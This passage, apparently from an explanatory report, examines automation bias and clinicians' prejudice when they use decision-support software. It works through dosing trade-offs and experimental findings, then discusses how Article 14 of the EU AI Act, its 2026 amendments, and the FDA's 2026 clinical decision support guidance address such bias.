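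A possible drawback is that clinicians become attached to their first answer. The GPs kept a wrong prescription in about 113 of the 181 cases in which the advice was right. Committing to an answer first may have contributed to this, but again there was no comparison group.

To see how the trade-off would work in the dosing example, suppose the right dose is 10 mg and answering first lowers the weight of advice from 0.8 to 0.3.

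| Case | Final error with a weight of 0.8 | Final error with a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor plans 10 mg, software wrongly recommends 20 mg | 8 mg too high | 3 mg too high |
| Prejudiced doctor plans 6 mg, software correctly recommends 10 mg | 0.8 mg too low | 2.8 mg too low |

Giving the software's advice less weight protects the first patient from the software's error but leaves most of the doctor's error uncorrected for the second. Urging doctors to trust the software would have the opposite effect if it raised that weight for everyone.

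Students who trusted the system more made more errors in Skitka's experiment, and GPs who trusted their system more switched their decisions more often in Goddard's, but neither experiment varied trust to test its effect.

The idea that more trust would curb prejudice is based only on reasoning, and there is reason to doubt it. Romeo and Conti cite work by Lu and Yin suggesting that people may rely too much on models that reinforce their biases and too little on models that could correct them. The risk is greatest when people are confident in their own judgment and understand little about AI. If Dr Marsh were told to trust the software, he might do so only when it recommended paracetamol. The campaign could then increase Dr Hall's automation bias and do nothing about Dr Marsh's prejudice.

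An experiment could test the effect of answering first by randomly assigning doctors to answer before or after seeing the advice, with some advice right and some wrong. If answering first reduces deference, the doctors who do so should make fewer errors when the advice is wrong, but they may also make more errors when it is right. Varying the patient's group as well would show whether those extra errors mainly affected patients about whom the doctors held a stereotype.

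### Reducing prejudice directly

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes measures researchers have suggested for reducing racial and gender bias in courts, particularly in the United States. These include reminding decision-makers that they are fallible, slowing decisions down, simplifying the task, designing screens that do not frustrate people, and keeping records that may reveal a pattern.

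Slower and simpler decisions could reduce automation bias too, since they leave more time and attention for checking. That would avoid the trade-off between the two biases, although hospitals would have to pay for the time. The suggestions concern judges, and we can only infer whether they would work for doctors using software.

Records of what Dr Marsh decided before he saw the software's advice would be especially useful. Answering first might make him more attached to his prejudice, but with records from many patients, an auditor could compare his first choices for people with the same medical needs.

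Software could also hide a patient's race or sex when it is medically irrelevant. That might help a radiologist who sees only an image, but not a doctor with the patient in the room.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which can include AI in medical devices. Its article on human oversight mentions automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier believe is the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law.

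The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text, with amendments up to 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that supply a system, must enable the people who oversee it "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output. Providers must also enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not specify how providers should make overseers aware of the tendency.

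These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

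For medical devices, the relevant date is 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed removing them from the Act's full scope, but according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them in. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, said in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that this was not the outcome it had sought. This could still change, because a separate Commission proposal, described in Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), would make the medical device regulations the primary framework.

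The experiments do not show that awareness is enough. Skitka's training is the closest test, because it taught people about the errors the EU rule is meant to prevent. Students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions after the training. If such training also fails to reduce missed events among doctors, an awareness rule would do little to prevent omission errors.

General warnings have not eliminated the errors either. Skitka's students, Lyell's students and Goddard's GPs all knew that the system could be wrong. The experiments did not compare these warnings with no warning, so they may have prevented some errors.

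Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty as merely a requirement to give notice. They argue that notice is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely.

A provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It can change the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees and how much training the doctor gets. Article 26 of the Act requires the hospital, as the "deployer", to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is plausible to read an awareness duty into the article, at least for causes that the deployer controls.

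Enforcing the duty would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single decision rarely proves bias. Dr Hall's changed order would look the same as one from a doctor who had carefully considered the warning and found it convincing. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. If a doctor repeatedly accepted complex advice within two seconds, for example, that would suggest the doctor was not checking it.

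They also warn that providers might protect themselves by encouraging users to doubt the system, which would harm hospitals and patients when users reject good advice. This is a legal argument about incentives, not an experimental finding, but the calculation from Goddard's results suggests that the harm could be large when the software is accurate.

Article 14 does not mention prejudices that overseers bring to the system. It aims more broadly to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, all of which a prejudiced decision could harm. But one of its main safeguards is the power to override the system, and Dr Marsh harmed his patient by overriding a correct recommendation.

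The article generally requires two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for clinical software. The pairs in Skitka's experiment did no better than individuals, but they monitored the aid together. Two clinicians who checked an output separately might do better, especially if neither could see the other's decision.

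### The FDA's guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. A 2016 law excludes software that meets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January and is not legally binding.

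To be excluded from regulation as a device, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. It must use medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines, to support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Mammography software remains a device because it analyses images, while a drug-interaction alert can qualify for the exclusion.

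The FDA discusses automation bias under the requirement for independent review, and its definition covers errors of both commission and omission. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the agency moved this passage there in 2026 from the criterion on supporting a professional's decision, where it had been in the 2022 version.

The FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. It therefore does not exclude software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from regulation as a medical device. It cites a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support for the claim about urgency, and the pathology experiment with a countdown gives this claim only weak support. The rule makes sense even if urgency has no effect on bias, because a doctor with no time to review the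 advice cannot catch its errors.

To enable independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. They should also describe the patients in the underlying data, so that clinicians can judge whether their own patients are similar. The output should identify missing or unexpected patient data without overloading the user with information.

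These are mostly explanations, which let users check a recommendation but do not ensure that they will. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability. Such a test would be much more informative if it included wrong recommendations and measured how many users caught them.

The 2026 guidance is also more permissive about software that recommends a single option. The FDA still interprets the law as excluding only software that does not give a specific directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

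Parasuraman and Manzey linked this kind of specific recommendation to more automation bias. The exception depends on the one displayed option being the right one, but a doctor looking at the screen cannot take that for granted. The requirement for independent review is therefore more important in these cases.

Software that advises patients instead of professionals does not qualify for the exclusion, although the FDA does not enforce its device rules against every such product. This matters for chatbots because patients usually have less medical knowledge to check an answer against.

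The FDA is still collecting evidence. *Drawing The Device Line* (2026), an article on the legal news site Mondaq, reports that in July the agency asked for comments on how software outside its device rules affects patient safety. The request covered user training and alert fatigue. A separate FDA paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invites comments until 19 October 2026 but proposes no rules.

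According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to two generative AI programs that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists to review. This status can speed up development and review, but it is not approval. A radiologist who starts from a draft has no independent first reading to compare it with. A hospital could withhold the draft until the radiologist has recorded the main findings, but that would use up some of the time the program is meant to save.
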